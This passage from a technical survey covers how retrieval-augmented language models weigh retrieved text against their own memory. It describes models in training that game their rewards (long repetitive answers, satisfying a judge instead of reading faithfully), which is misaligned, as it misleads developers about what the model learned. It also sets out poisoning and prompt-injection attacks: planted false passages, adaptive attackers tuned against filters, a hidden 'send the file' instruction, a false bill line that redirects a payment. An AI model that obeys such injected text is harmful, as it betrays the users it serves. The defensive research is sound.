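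A conflict detector shows that a passage disagrees with the model's memory, but not whether the passage is false. A perfect detector fires on every knowledge conflict, so t and f both equal 1 and the score is (1 − q)m, the same as for always using memory. The detector can still limit an intervention to the questions where the two sources disagree, which should reduce side effects on the others.

CK-PLUG has a single setting that controls how much the model relies on the passage or on its own memory. In LLaMA3-8B, adjusting this setting moved the share of remembered answers between 9.9% and 71.9%, compared with 42.1% without CK-PLUG. An adaptive mode chooses the setting based on the model's confidence in both sources, and *Parameters vs. Context* reports consistent improvements with it on ordinary RAG tasks. Because this mode relies on confidence, outdated facts that the model is sure of could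 mislead it too.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates whether a passage is about the question, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. The system passes these estimates to the model as a few learned vectors in the input. Across seven benchmarks, the share of cases in which a misleading passage overrode the model's answer fell by 29.3 percentage points. That corresponds to a higher detection rate for misleading passages, but its value in a mostly reliable collection would depend on how many correct passages the system also made the model reject.

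Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIDES* that a single setting is too coarse even within one answer, because the influence of parametric memory varies from token to token. They aim to make models follow retrieved evidence more closely, so this finer control still depends on the evidence being right.

### Gated steering

The control can also contain its own rule. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, attach a small gate to every FFN in the model. The gate reads the current hidden state and decides how strongly that FFN contributes, on the theory that FFNs supply much of the stored knowledge. The method was originally called *SHIFT* (2026). If h is the hidden state that enters the FFN, the gate's value is

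α = 2σ(wᵀh + b),

where w and b are learned, and the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The FFN's output is multiplied by α before it joins the hidden state. A value below 1 weakens the FFN and a value above 1 strengthens it. The gates start with w = 0 and b = 0, so every α is 1 and the model initially behaves as usual.

The researchers trained only the gates, not the model's own weights. About half of the training examples paired a wrong remembered answer with a correct passage, and the other half paired a correct remembered answer with an unhelpful or misleading passage. The model generated four answers for each example, and training reinforced those that were correct and properly formatted. For Llama 3.1 8B, this meant training about 131,000 parameters, or 0.0016% of the model's size.

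Qwen3-8B's average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose from 40.5 to 52.0 over six question sets when the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong. It stayed at 66.1 when the passage was right and memory was wrong. A good signal should have this effect, helping the model resist more wrong passages with no measurable loss on right ones. If the passage were right in 90% of conflicts, the overall gain would be about one point.

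Gates with fixed settings also helped little. When the researchers trained gates that could not respond to the input, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 60.2 on three ordinary question sets, compared with 59.9 without gates. The full method raised the average to 69.1. Part of that gain came from learning the answer format, since rewarding only the format produced an average of 65.2. With Qwen3-8B, the full method added only about one point on the same sets, and the fixed gates added almost nothing.

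It is less clear whether the gates detect false claims. The researchers chose "wrong" passages that resembled the question but didn't contain the remembered answer, and many were probably irrelevant rather than false. For example, a question about the footballer Joe Ford came with a passage about Peter Ford. Recognising that a passage is about someone else is easier than recognising a well-written falsehood.

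Results on ConFiQA, whose passages do state false answers, support this doubt. The test counts the passage's answer as correct, and the gates raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.2% to 28.6% on one-step questions and from 21.3% to 30.3% on multi-step questions. The gated model therefore repeated false claims more often than the original. Li, Huang and colleagues correctly present this as greater faithfulness, but an operator would want a signal for false passages to have the opposite effect.

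They also tested whether the gate values alone could be used to tell which source is right. A simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.707, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If its scores for right and wrong passages were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flagged 5% of the right passages would catch about 19% of the wrong ones. The ratio of t to f would then be about 4, short of the 9 required when q is 0.9. The gates may still help by changing how the model processes the text, as the results with irrelevant passages suggest, but their values would be a poor way to detect wrong passages.

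Side effects were small. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 0.1 points and Qwen3-1.7B's by 1.2.

### Reporting the disagreement or declining to choose

A weak signal may be more useful for alerting a person than for choosing an answer. In 1,000 conflicts with q = 0.9, t = 0.6, f = 0.10 and m = 1, the warning fires 150 times, on 60 wrong passages and 90 right ones. If the model switches to memory each time, it gives 130 wrong answers in total, compared with 100 if it always follows the passage. If it instead reports both answers in those 150 cases, the right one is always included, and the only unflagged errors come from the 40 wrong passages that didn't trigger the warning.

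The user then has to resolve 150 disagreements, which is reasonable if the model identifies the passage and the user can check it. Telling the user only that the sources differ would be much less helpful. If nobody can check, as in an automated process, the model can decline to answer. In this example, the passage is still right in 60% of the cases that trigger a warning. If a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, declining is better than choosing either source.

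Declining too often also makes a model less useful. The prompt that Lai and Huang used to let GPT-5.1 abstain lowered its accuracy with true passages by nearly 30 points. A model doesn't necessarily hedge more on facts it knows less well. When its own earlier answer was in the conversation, DeepSeek V3 gave neither that answer nor the false one in 25.5% of cases. Jeripity Venkata found no significant difference between obscure and well-known facts, so a user could learn little from the hedging about how well the model knew the answer.

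Situated faithfulness doesn't measure this option well, because it counts every answer as either correct or incorrect. A fair test would record separately how often the model reports a real conflict, how often it reports one that doesn't exist, and how often it gives a wrong answer without comment. Steering the model towards the context can make these uncommented wrong answers more common, as the Swedish krona example shows.

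### When the document should win whether or not it is true

Some tasks require the model to report what a document says, even if it is false. Someone who wants a summary of a misleading article, a translation of a political speech or a list of the claims in a legal complaint needs the errors preserved. If the model silently corrects them, it misrepresents the document. The passage is the authority on its own contents, so q is effectively 1 and no warning signal can improve the score. The model can still add a correction if it keeps it separate from the summary.

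In the simplest case, the prompt tells the model to rely only on the document, and current models do this well. When Jeripity Venkata gave five models this instruction, all of them repeated the document's false answer essentially every time. For short factual questions, an operator who knows that the model should rely only on the document can therefore say so in the prompt and doesn't need an internal control.

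The same instruction lowers accuracy when retrieval has failed and the user wants a correct answer. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models facts about an unrelated subject. Their average F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.231 when they could also use their own knowledge and 0.005 when the prompt restricted them to the supplied facts. With no facts at all, the scores were 0.299 and 0.035. The low scores are acceptable for a system that must answer only from its documents.

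It is still unknown how much the restriction helps or hurts when the supplied facts are right. The two prompts also produced answers in different formats, and Canedo found that a change to the scoring program reversed which prompt scored higher.

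## False passages and hidden instructions in retrieved text

A rule for deciding which passages to trust can work well if false ones turn up at a steady rate. An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing which question gets false passages, so a collection that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong on the one question the attacker targets.

Suppose a company's assistant answers customers from the company's documents. The text it retrieves can go wrong in three ways:

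- An honest error: the manual still gives last year's refund period.
- A poisoned passage: someone plants a page with a false refund period.
- An injected instruction: a page contains a line telling the assistant to send the customer's file to an outside address.

When a retrieved passage contains an honest error, increasing the model's reliance on context makes it repeat the error more often. Reducing that reliance helps only if the model learned the right answer in training, and it is unlikely to have learned a particular company's refund period. The same is true of a poisoned passage, except that the attacker can target facts the model probably didn't learn, such as recent, private or obscure ones.

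Injected instructions are a different problem from false passages, because the model has no stored fact to fall back on when a document contains a command such as "send the file". Lowering the model's reliance on context might make it ignore the command, but only by making it ignore the document the user asked about. The model needs to use the document's information without obeying its commands.

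### How far memory protects against poisoned passages

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) set the pattern for later research on poisoning. It measures the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the model gives the attacker's answer. In many settings this rate was between 86% and 99%. Some attacks failed because the system also retrieved genuine passages, and others because the model relied on what it had learned in training.

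A model's memory can protect it from false passages on well-known subjects. *CtrlRAG* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 could give the right answer even when every retrieved passage was malicious. Every attack succeeded on less than 48% of the Natural Questions items. But when a question asked for data instead of general knowledge, the models tended to adopt what the passage supplied.

Li, Guo and Xu (2027) show the limits more clearly in a study of smaller models, *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*. They planted up to three false passages for each of 1,000 Natural Questions items and gave Qwen2.5-7B the five highest-ranked passages. Without an attack, the model answered 32.8% of the questions correctly. With at least one planted passage among the five, it answered 15.8% correctly and gave the attacker's answer 57.6% of the time.

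The same model answered 15.5% of the questions correctly from memory alone. Ignoring every passage would therefore not have improved accuracy even if every question had been under attack, and it would have halved accuracy when there was no attack. It would have reduced the attacker's control, because without passages the model gave the attacker's answer to only 13.8% of the questions. This reduction matters if the attacker's chosen error does more harm than a random one. A larger model could answer more questions from memory, but not those that depend on private or recent information.

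One planted passage is often enough to mislead a model. Li and colleagues kept the question and the genuine passages fixed and varied the number of false ones. The model gave the attacker's answer 6.4% of the time with no false passages, 48.4% with one, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three.

### When false passages support one another

A common defence is to look for agreement among the retrieved passages. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, while ReliabilityRAG looks for a consistent set of sources. In this experiment the two methods gave identical results. Attack success was 22.8% with one planted passage among the five and 59.1% with three. The planted passages made the same claim in different words, so looking for agreement helped the attacker.

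The table shows how several defences performed, in percent. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when nobody has planted anything. Attack success is measured only on questions for which the system retrieved at least one planted passage.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| CoCoA | 30.2 | 55.5 |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 21.6 | 51.2 |
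| TrustRAG, without memory check | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| TrustRAG, with memory check | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| BiRD | 22.2 | 18.2 |
| CoordGuard, always on | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| CoordGuard, with threshold | 31.5 | 33.1 |

CoCoA adjusts next-word probabilities to balance the passage against the model's memory. Both CoCoA and context-aware decoding (CAD) are designed on the assumption that the passage is usually the better source, and neither changed the attack's success rate much. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, CAD raised the rate from 73.5% to 76.4%.

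The two TrustRAG rows come closest to testing memory as a defence. The first version filters passages by how they cluster, and the second also compares them with the model's own knowledge. Adding the comparison lowered attack success by four points and clean accuracy by eight. Accuracy under attack also fell, from 18.7% to 16.7%, so the model was not recovering right answers from memory. Li and colleagues conclude that the comparison did not restore robustness.

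CoordGuard, their own defence, makes no judgement about truth. It looks for groups of passages that resemble both the question and one another. Let S_ij be the similarity between passages i and j, and s_i the similarity between passage i and the question. Each pair gets the weight

W_ij = S_ij · min(s_i, s_j).

The system links pairs whose weight is unusually high for that question and removes the most suspicious linked group. The version with a threshold removes a group only if its score is higher than most scores from honest retrievals.

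Genuine passages about the same event also resemble one another, which explains the loss of clean accuracy. In 80% of the unattacked questions where CoordGuard lowered accuracy, the group it removed contained the only passages that supported the right answer. The loss varies by dataset. On HotpotQA, the always-on version lowered attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and clean accuracy by only 1.6 points.

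Removing false passages does not by itself ensure a right answer. Among questions where the attack had worked, the model with CoordGuard gave the right answer in 21.0% of cases, the attacker's answer in 12.2% and another wrong answer in 60.8%. Farahani and colleagues found that steering a model away from copying can have the same result. When the CoordGuard researchers replaced the deleted passages with lower-ranked ones, the share of right answers rose to 40.2%. But their setup guaranteed that none of the replacements were planted, which an operator can't assume.

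### Two more filters and what they cost

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei et al., 2026) uses a similar idea. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by meaning. It then deletes the group of three or more passages that scores highest on relevance, size and compactness.

With five planted passages per question on Natural Questions, GuardRAG lowered attack success from 40% to 0% in GPT-4o and from 80% to 2% in Llama-2-13B. Accuracy under attack rose from 63% to 86% in GPT-4o and from 27% to 86% in Llama. Accuracy without an attack was 90% on ordinary passages, but 72% when the correct passages were paraphrases of one another. An operator whose collection contains many reports of the same event would therefore lose much more accuracy by using this defence than one whose documents rarely overlap.

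These scores count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response. Under one type of attack, GPT-5 with GuardRAG included the right answer in 99% of its responses and the attacker's answer in 13%, so at least 12% contained both. Some of those responses may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it, as an operator would want from a model that reports disagreements.

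*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three filters. The first groups passages by meaning and keeps the largest group, the second removes passages whose opening closely repeats the question, and the third removes passages that clearly contradict the model's answer from memory. The tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and 100 questions from each of three question sets.

On Natural Questions, the first two filters lowered attack success from 67% to 3%. Accuracy under attack rose from 33% to 74%, close to the model's 76% with no defence and no attack. Bin Munir and colleagues call the 74% "clean accuracy", but they measured it on attacked questions, so it doesn't show how much the filters lower accuracy when there is no attack.

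The memory check alone did nothing to stop the attack, which succeeded 68% of the time. When the attacker reworded the planted passages to get past the second filter, adding the memory check to the other two defenses lowered attack success from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. Against the ordinary attack, however, adding it raised attack success from 3% to 9%. The researchers attribute this to the check discarding genuine passages that differed from the model's predictions.

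They also tried ten questions about events after the model's training data ended. The memory check abstained on all ten, which was correct because the model had no basis for rejecting anything, but this left all the filtering to the other filters.

### Poisoners who know the defence

Filters are less effective when the attacker knows what they look for. Jiao and colleagues let an attacker use feedback from GuardRAG to choose less tightly grouped passages. The attack succeeded 77% of the time without GuardRAG and 23% with it, compared with 6% for a simpler attempt to spread the passages out. GuardRAG still stopped most of the attacks, but a 23% success rate is high if the attacker needs only one wrong answer.

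CoordGuard held up somewhat better. When the attacker selected passages that both fooled the model and looked less coordinated, attack success rose from 59% to 74% without a defence and from 16.6% to 22.5% with CoordGuard always on. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises against the whole system at once, and Bin Munir and colleagues did not test one who knows which model their first filter uses.

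A mathematical guarantee can also promise less than it seems to. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, describe RAGuard, which retrieves more passages than usual and removes those with unnatural wording or a suspiciously close match to the question. They prove that accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−ck), with c = ⅓(½ − x)²x,

where k is the number of passages given to the model and x is the probability that a retrieved passage is poisoned and survives the filters. The largest possible value of c is 1/162, reached when x is 1/6. With five passages, the theorem therefore never guarantees more than about 3% accuracy.

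The proof also assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of its passages are honest. That assumption failed in the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, where the attack succeeded 48.4% of the time even though four of the five passages were honest. The theorem is therefore no reason to trust RAGuard, though RAGuard may still perform well in practice.

### Internal controls under poisoning

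A short literature search in October 2026 found no test of head pruning, JuICE or context-memory steering against poisoned passages or injected instructions. Such a test may exist, but for now the evidence for these controls comes from experiments in which nobody was trying to defeat them.

Those experiments give some reason for doubt. When Lou and colleagues strengthened the evidence for the false answer from 1 to 8 on their scale, the share of remembered answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 33.7% to 17.1% without steering and from 56.8% to 47.9% with steering towards memory. Steering helped more when the evidence was stronger, but the model still gave the remembered answer less than half the time. An attacker who can plant several passages can strengthen the evidence in much the same way, and can also choose the wording.

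Defending against false passages also requires steering the model towards recalling what it learned in training. Farahani and colleagues found this harder in small models than making them copy from the context. An irrelevant passage can also displace a remembered answer, even if it states no competing answer. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work on six models in which an irrelevant passage caused the trained answer to disappear in more than 60% of cases.

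Raising a model's reliance on context would probably make poisoning worse. Zhang and colleagues steer models with a small set of sparse-autoencoder features. They took the settings they had found on simple swapped answers and applied them to FaithEval, whose passages are written from scratch around a false answer. The models followed these passages more closely. The researchers count this as an improvement, but an attacker would write the same kind of passage.

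Two other methods use a model's internal activity against poisoning, though neither controls the choice between context and memory. Normally, tokens in one retrieved passage can attend to the passages before it. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland block this attention in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), so that passages can't influence one another while the model reads them. They report that this works substantially better than ordinary attention under several attack strategies, and that combining it with existing defences improves results further.

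*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) measures how much attention each passage receives as the model writes its response. When all the passages are honest and relevant, they receive roughly equal attention, with slightly more going to text later in the context. A successful attack that plants only a few passages tends to concentrate attention on them. The measure averages over all heads and layers, so it doesn't depend on any one head keeping the same function. But attackers who optimise against it can partly hide the pattern.

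This signal could complement a filter such as CoordGuard, though nobody seems to have tried combining them. CoordGuard needs at least two similar passages to form a group. In the controlled experiment, with CoordGuard in place, attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time with one planted passage but only 6.7% with two. Concentrated attention should be easiest to see when there is only one false passage.

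### Training a model to treat documents as data

One of the two main ways to train models against injected instructions is to rank the sources of instructions. In the instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers described in 2024, the developer's system message has the highest authority, followed by the user's message, then retrieved text and tool outputs. From training examples, the model learns to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and to answer as if conflicting ones were absent.

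The other way separates instructions from data. StruQ uses reserved markers to divide the user's request from the document, and removes any copies of those markers from the document so that an attacker can't fake the boundary. Developers then train the model on examples in which the document contains instructions but the answer follows only the user's request. SecAlign instead gives the model two answers to the same input and trains it to prefer the one that does what the user asked over the one that follows the document's instructions.

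Neither approach teaches a model which claims are true. A perfectly trained model could refuse every command in the refund page and still tell the customer the wrong refund period. A filter that removed every false statement might still leave a page of true statements that also contained a command.

A document should sometimes have some authority. A user may write, "Do what the email asks", and the model then has to decide how far that permission extends. A rule that treats all retrieved text as data would make the model refuse this legitimate request.

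### Steering against injected instructions

An operator can also try to separate commands from data without retraining the model. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) searched for a direction in the hidden state that makes a model treat text as an instruction. He ran the model on pairs of matching episodes in which it followed an embedded instruction in one and resisted it in the other. He then took the average difference between their hidden states as a candidate direction d.

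He kept a direction only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer injected instructions and adding it made the model follow more, without stopping the model from doing its task. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction raised the share of injected instructions that the model followed from 13.5% to 55.8%. Many candidates failed this kind of test, including two that separated attacks from ordinary text very well, so a direction that can detect attacks may not be able to prevent them.

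At a few layers, the defence replaces the hidden state h of every token in a tool's output with

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖,

where α sets the strength and σ adjusts for how much hidden states normally vary along d. The fraction has length 1, so multiplying by ‖h‖ restores the original length and only the direction of h changes. The user's message stays as it was. Because the change applies to all retrieved text, there is no detector for an attacker to fool.

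The table shows results on AgentDojo, a test in which models carry out tasks using tools, some of which return injected instructions. The last column gives the tasks completed with the defence on and no attack, as a percentage of those completed without the defence.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence (%) | Attacks that succeed, CounterSteer (%) | Ordinary tasks retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
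| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5 | 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9 | 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2 | 5.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

This is strong evidence that steering can reduce a specific weakness with only a modest loss of ordinary performance. The figures come from a single author testing his own method on open-weight models, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. The loss can be larger on harder work. On AgentDyn, a more open-ended test, GLM-4.5-Air retained 78.8% of its ordinary performance.

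CounterSteer targets whether a model treats text as a command, while context-memory steering targets whether it answers from the context or from memory. The two could work against each other. Lou and colleagues found that steering towards supplied text slightly improved a model's ability to follow rules in its prompt. If this steering doesn't distinguish the user's rules from an attacker's, it might also make the model more likely to follow injected instructions. The improvement was small, so the danger may be too, but an operator should test for it before using such a control on text from the web.

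### Attackers who adapt their instructions

Russinovich also used AutoDojo, an automated attacker that repeatedly rewrites each injected instruction after seeing how the defended system responds. After six rounds, attacks succeeded in 67.3% of cases against undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% with CounterSteer. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 73.0% and 18.8%. CounterSteer cut successful attacks by about three quarters, but attacks on the defended models still succeeded more than twice as often as in the fixed test.

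Some defences that looked useful on the fixed test almost stopped working against the adaptive attacker. On the fixed test, PromptGuard-2, a classifier that filters out suspected injections, lowered the attack success rate in gpt-oss-20b from 48.3% to 20.5% with no loss on ordinary tasks. Against the adaptive attacker, the rate was close to the rate with no defence.

Knowing the exact steering vector did not help an attacker much. Attackers who had the vector and used an automated search for text that would defeat it succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. In another test, Russinovich replayed 2,052 attacks based on texts that people had used successfully in a public competition. Of these, 128 succeeded against undefended gpt-oss-20b, and none succeeded against the same model with CounterSteer. Replaying old attacks is a weaker test than letting people write new ones against the defence.

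CounterSteer was much less effective when the attacker kept the same tool but changed a detail of its use. For example, a user might ask an assistant to pay a bill, and the attacker would try to send the payment to a different account. Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 such cases. The attack succeeded with at least one wording in all 18 cases without a defence, in 13 with CounterSteer and in one with SecAlign. SecAlign's training-based defence was clearly better here, although its training had included the same families of wording.

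This seems to depend on where the model decides whether to obey. When an injected instruction calls for a new action, the decision can be detected in the hidden states of the retrieved text, so changing those states can stop the model from obeying. When the attack only altered a detail, Russinovich could not detect the decision in those states. It could be detected once the model was writing the detail, but changing the hidden states at that point did not stop the attack either.

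AutoDojo's banking tasks were the hardest for every defence tested on gpt-oss-20b, and the most successful attack on them was a false line on a bill that contained no command. The user had told the assistant to pay what the bill said, so the line worked as a poisoned passage and the assistant made a payment based on it. Ignoring commands in retrieved text doesn't prevent this, and neither does relying on the model's memory, because the bill wasn't in its training data. Russinovich suggests tracking where each detail of an action came from. A system that did so could ask the user to confirm an account number that appears only in a retrieved document.

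## Training models to use supplied text well

Training is an alternative to filters, steering and pruning. What the model learns depends on what the training rewards. Most methods reward agreement with the passage, but one rewards keeping to correct knowledge when the passage is wrong. (StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model not to obey commands in documents, teach neither skill.)

### Fine-tuning on swapped answers

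The answer swap that Longpre and colleagues designed as a test can also produce training data. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, made 99,094 examples this way from SQuAD and TriviaQA, two large sets of questions with passages that contain the answers. One example goes through these steps:

1. The software takes the question "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" and recognises the answer in the passage, "Saint Bernadette Soubirous", as a person's name.
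2. It draws another person's name, "Kiyomori", from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers.
3. It replaces the old name throughout the passage and records "Kiyomori" as the right answer.
4. A developer gives the model the altered passage and the question, and adjusts the weights to make "Kiyomori" more probable.

The last step minimises the loss

L = −log P(Kiyomori | passage, question).

Suppose each name is one token, and the model gives "Kiyomori" a probability of 0.2 and "Bernadette" 0.7. The loss L is then 1.61. Its slope with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the right answer and p for any other token, where p is the token's probability. That gives −0.8 for "Kiyomori" and +0.7 for "Bernadette". Training moves each weight w a small step in the direction that reduces L, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. This raises the score of "Kiyomori" and lowers that of "Bernadette".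 Nothing in the model's memory connects Kiyomori with Lourdes, so unless the model memorises the example, it can improve only by getting better at copying from the passage.

All 200 examples in an audit passed, but the audit only checked points such as whether the new name was present and the old one gone, not whether the passage made sense. One altered passage gives "Amritsar, Illinois" as the singer David Soul's birthplace. In another published example, the target answer is Sri Lanka, but the altered passage, as printed, still names the Maldives. If that error is in the data and not just in the paper, the example trains a model to give an answer that the passage doesn't contain. The software also dropped 43% of the original questions, mostly because the answer wasn't a name, date or number, so the data include no explanations or yes-or-no answers. According to the acknowledgements, an AI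 agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human supervision.

Ju and colleagues didn't train a model on their data, so evidence for this kind of training has to come from other work. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier method, Knowledge-Aware Fine-Tuning (KAFT), which uses swapped answers and irrelevant passages. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave the passage's answer 15.2% of the time before training, 67.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71.0% after KAFT, averaged over the three parts of ConFiQA.

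ConFiQA's passages state false answers, so the same figures also measure over-obedience. After KAFT, the model repeated a planted falsehood more than four times as often as before. Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of that increase too, so swapped answers are not the only cause. A model can presumably learn to trust passages too much from any training data in which the passage is always right. Minder and colleagues avoided this by adding an instruction to each training example, either to follow the passage or to ignore it, and their model learned to do both.

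### Ranking the passage's answer above the remembered one

Fine-tuning shows the model only the answer it should give. Preference training also shows it an answer to avoid. *Context-DPO* (2024), the fine-tuning baseline in the ContextFocus experiments, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of such pairs. Let x be the prompt, y_w the answer that follows the passage and y_l the remembered answer. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that an unchanged copy of the original model gives it. The loss for one pair is

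L = −log σ(z), with z = β·log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β·log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

The function σ is the same as in SPARK's gates, and β controls how far the model departs from the original.

In the Lourdes example, suppose y_w is "Kiyomori", y_l is "Bernadette" and β is 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so z is 0 and L is 0.69. If training raises the probability of "Kiyomori" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of "Bernadette" from 0.7 to 0.2, z becomes 1.10 + 1.25 = 2.35 and L falls to 0.09. The strength of each update is proportional to β(1 − σ(z)), which falls from 0.5 to 0.09. A pair that the model already ranks correctly therefore has little further influence on the weights.

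The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, which is a weakness. If "Bernadette" fell to 0.01 and "Kiyomori" also fell, to 0.1, L would be 0.03. That would be an even better score, although the grounded answer would be half as likely as before training.

Huang, Liu and colleagues' results show a similar pattern on two question sets. On SearchQA, Context-DPO reduced remembered answers from 10.6% to 5.6%, but answers from the passage also fell, from 66.8% to 64.1%. On TriviaQA, remembered answers fell from 11.5% to 8.7% and answers from the passage from 61.8% to 58.7%. The training loss allows both to fall, though the figures don't prove that the loss was the cause. On one-step ConFiQA questions, the trained model gave the passage's answer 81.8% of the time, against the 58.4% Anand and colleagues measured for the same method. They used a slightly newer Llama model, but such a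 large difference suggests that the result depends heavily on how a team carries out the training.

### Rewarding answers that depend on the documents

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes those with higher scores more probable. If the score measures only correctness, a correct answer from memory scores as high as one from the documents. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the CtrlRAG attack) therefore rewards an answer for becoming less probable when a supporting document is missing.

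Let q be the question, D the retrieved documents and d one of the documents that the dataset marks as supporting the answer. The evidential contribution of an answer y is

E(y) = log P(y | q, D) − min over d of log P(y | q, D without d).

The minimum picks out the document whose removal hurts the answer most. For an answer of T tokens, the contrastive likelihood reward is

R(y) = E(y) / √T if E(y) > 1, and 0 otherwise.

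Suppose a 16-token answer has a log-probability of −4 with all the documents and −12 without the key one. The difference, E, is 8, and the reward is 8/4 = 2. An answer from memory might have log-probabilities of −4 and −4.5. Its E of 0.5 is below the threshold, so it gets no reward.

A model can also faithfully repeat a document's mistake, so a combined version rescales the rewards within each group of answers to run from 0 to 1 and sets the reward of any incorrect answer to 0. For example, if four answers have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the third is incorrect, the rewards become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The program then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The update makes the tokens of the first two answers more probable and those of the other two less so.

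Tan and colleagues fine-tuned two models, then applied different rewards. The table shows percent accuracy with the models' reasoning mode on. PRGB, one of the seven tests, uses placeholders to keep the model from answering from memory.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, all tests | Qwen3-8B, PRGB | Qwen3-30B-A3B, all tests | Qwen3-30B-A3B, PRGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
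| Correctness reward | 83.6 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| Contrastive reward | 83.8 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| Both combined | 85.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 88.9 |

The combined reward beats the correctness reward by less than two points on average and by about three on PRGB. The paper overstates the result when it claims a lead of over three points on PRGB in every comparison, since Qwen3-8B without reasoning scored 76.6% with either reward alone. Still, the method worked in a model that reasons before answering and in a mixture-of-experts model, neither of which the studies of copying heads covered.

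The training also seems to have left parametric memory intact. Accuracy without documents stayed roughly constant and ended at 27.9%, while accuracy with documents reached 83.8%. But the reward does not account for false documents, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it may penalise a correct answer for contradicting one.

### Rewarding the steps of a search

A search agent is a model that alternates between reasoning, querying a search engine and reading the results. It can reach the right answer while ignoring what it found. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studied Search-R1, an agent whose training rewarded only correct final answers. On HotpotQA, a judge model rated the agent's reasoning after a search as faithful to the retrieved text in only 56% of cases.

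Their training method, VERITAS, adds two small rewards:

R = R_answer + 0.05·R_reading + 0.02·R_conclusion.

R_answer is 1 if the final answer is correct. R_reading is a judge model's score for whether the agent's reasoning follows from the text it has just retrieved. R_conclusion reflects whether the final answer appears in the reasoning just before it. In an episode with one search, a correct answer with both steps faithful receives 1.07, a correct answer with neither receives 1.00, and a wrong answer with both receives 0.07. Training raises the probability of the choices the agent made in episodes that received more reward than expected. Correctness affects the reward far more than faithfulness does, so the faithfulness rewards mostly separate episodes that are equally correct.

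With R_answer and R_reading alone, average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and faithful reading rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. (The paper gives the gain in faithful reading as around 14%, which is relative to the starting value.) The full formula gave nearly the same results. The researchers measured faithful reading with the same judge that supplied the reward, so the agent may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. Before the training, the judge had agreed with a human's labels on 91 of 100 examples, but that doesn't show how accurate it remains when an agent is trained to score well with it. On 2Wiki, whose questions require several facts, faithful reading barely changed.

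### When the model games the reward

A model in training can earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted. In CTRL-RAG, every token can add to E, so without a correction for length, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers that ran into the length limit. Dividing E by the answer's length T, instead of by √T, kept the length constant but slowed learning. Developers often guard against this kind of problem by penalizing the model for moving away from its original version, but that penalty worked against this reward. Training collapsed within 20 steps at all four penalty strengths that Tan and colleagues tried, so they left the penalty out.

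In VERITAS, applying the faithfulness reward from the start raised faithful reading to 76.6% but left accuracy at 43.3%. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking. They achieved the better balance reported above by rewarding only correct answers during the first pass through the data and then phasing in the faithfulness reward.

A version of Search-R1 with an added reward for correct formatting was slightly more accurate, at 43.6% compared with 43.1%, but faithful reading fell from 60.8% to 36.3%, and the share of final answers that appeared in the preceding reasoning fell from 80.8% to 15.0%. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed both declines. The agent often went straight from one search to the next without discussing what it had found, until it reached the limit and had to answer.

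### Training a model to keep what it knows

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes Knowledgeable-R1, which trains a model to answer from memory when the retrieved passage is misleading. A model that usually follows the passage rarely answers from memory when the passage is in its prompt, so ordinary reinforcement learning has few chances to reward it for doing so. Knowledgeable-R1 creates those chances in four steps.

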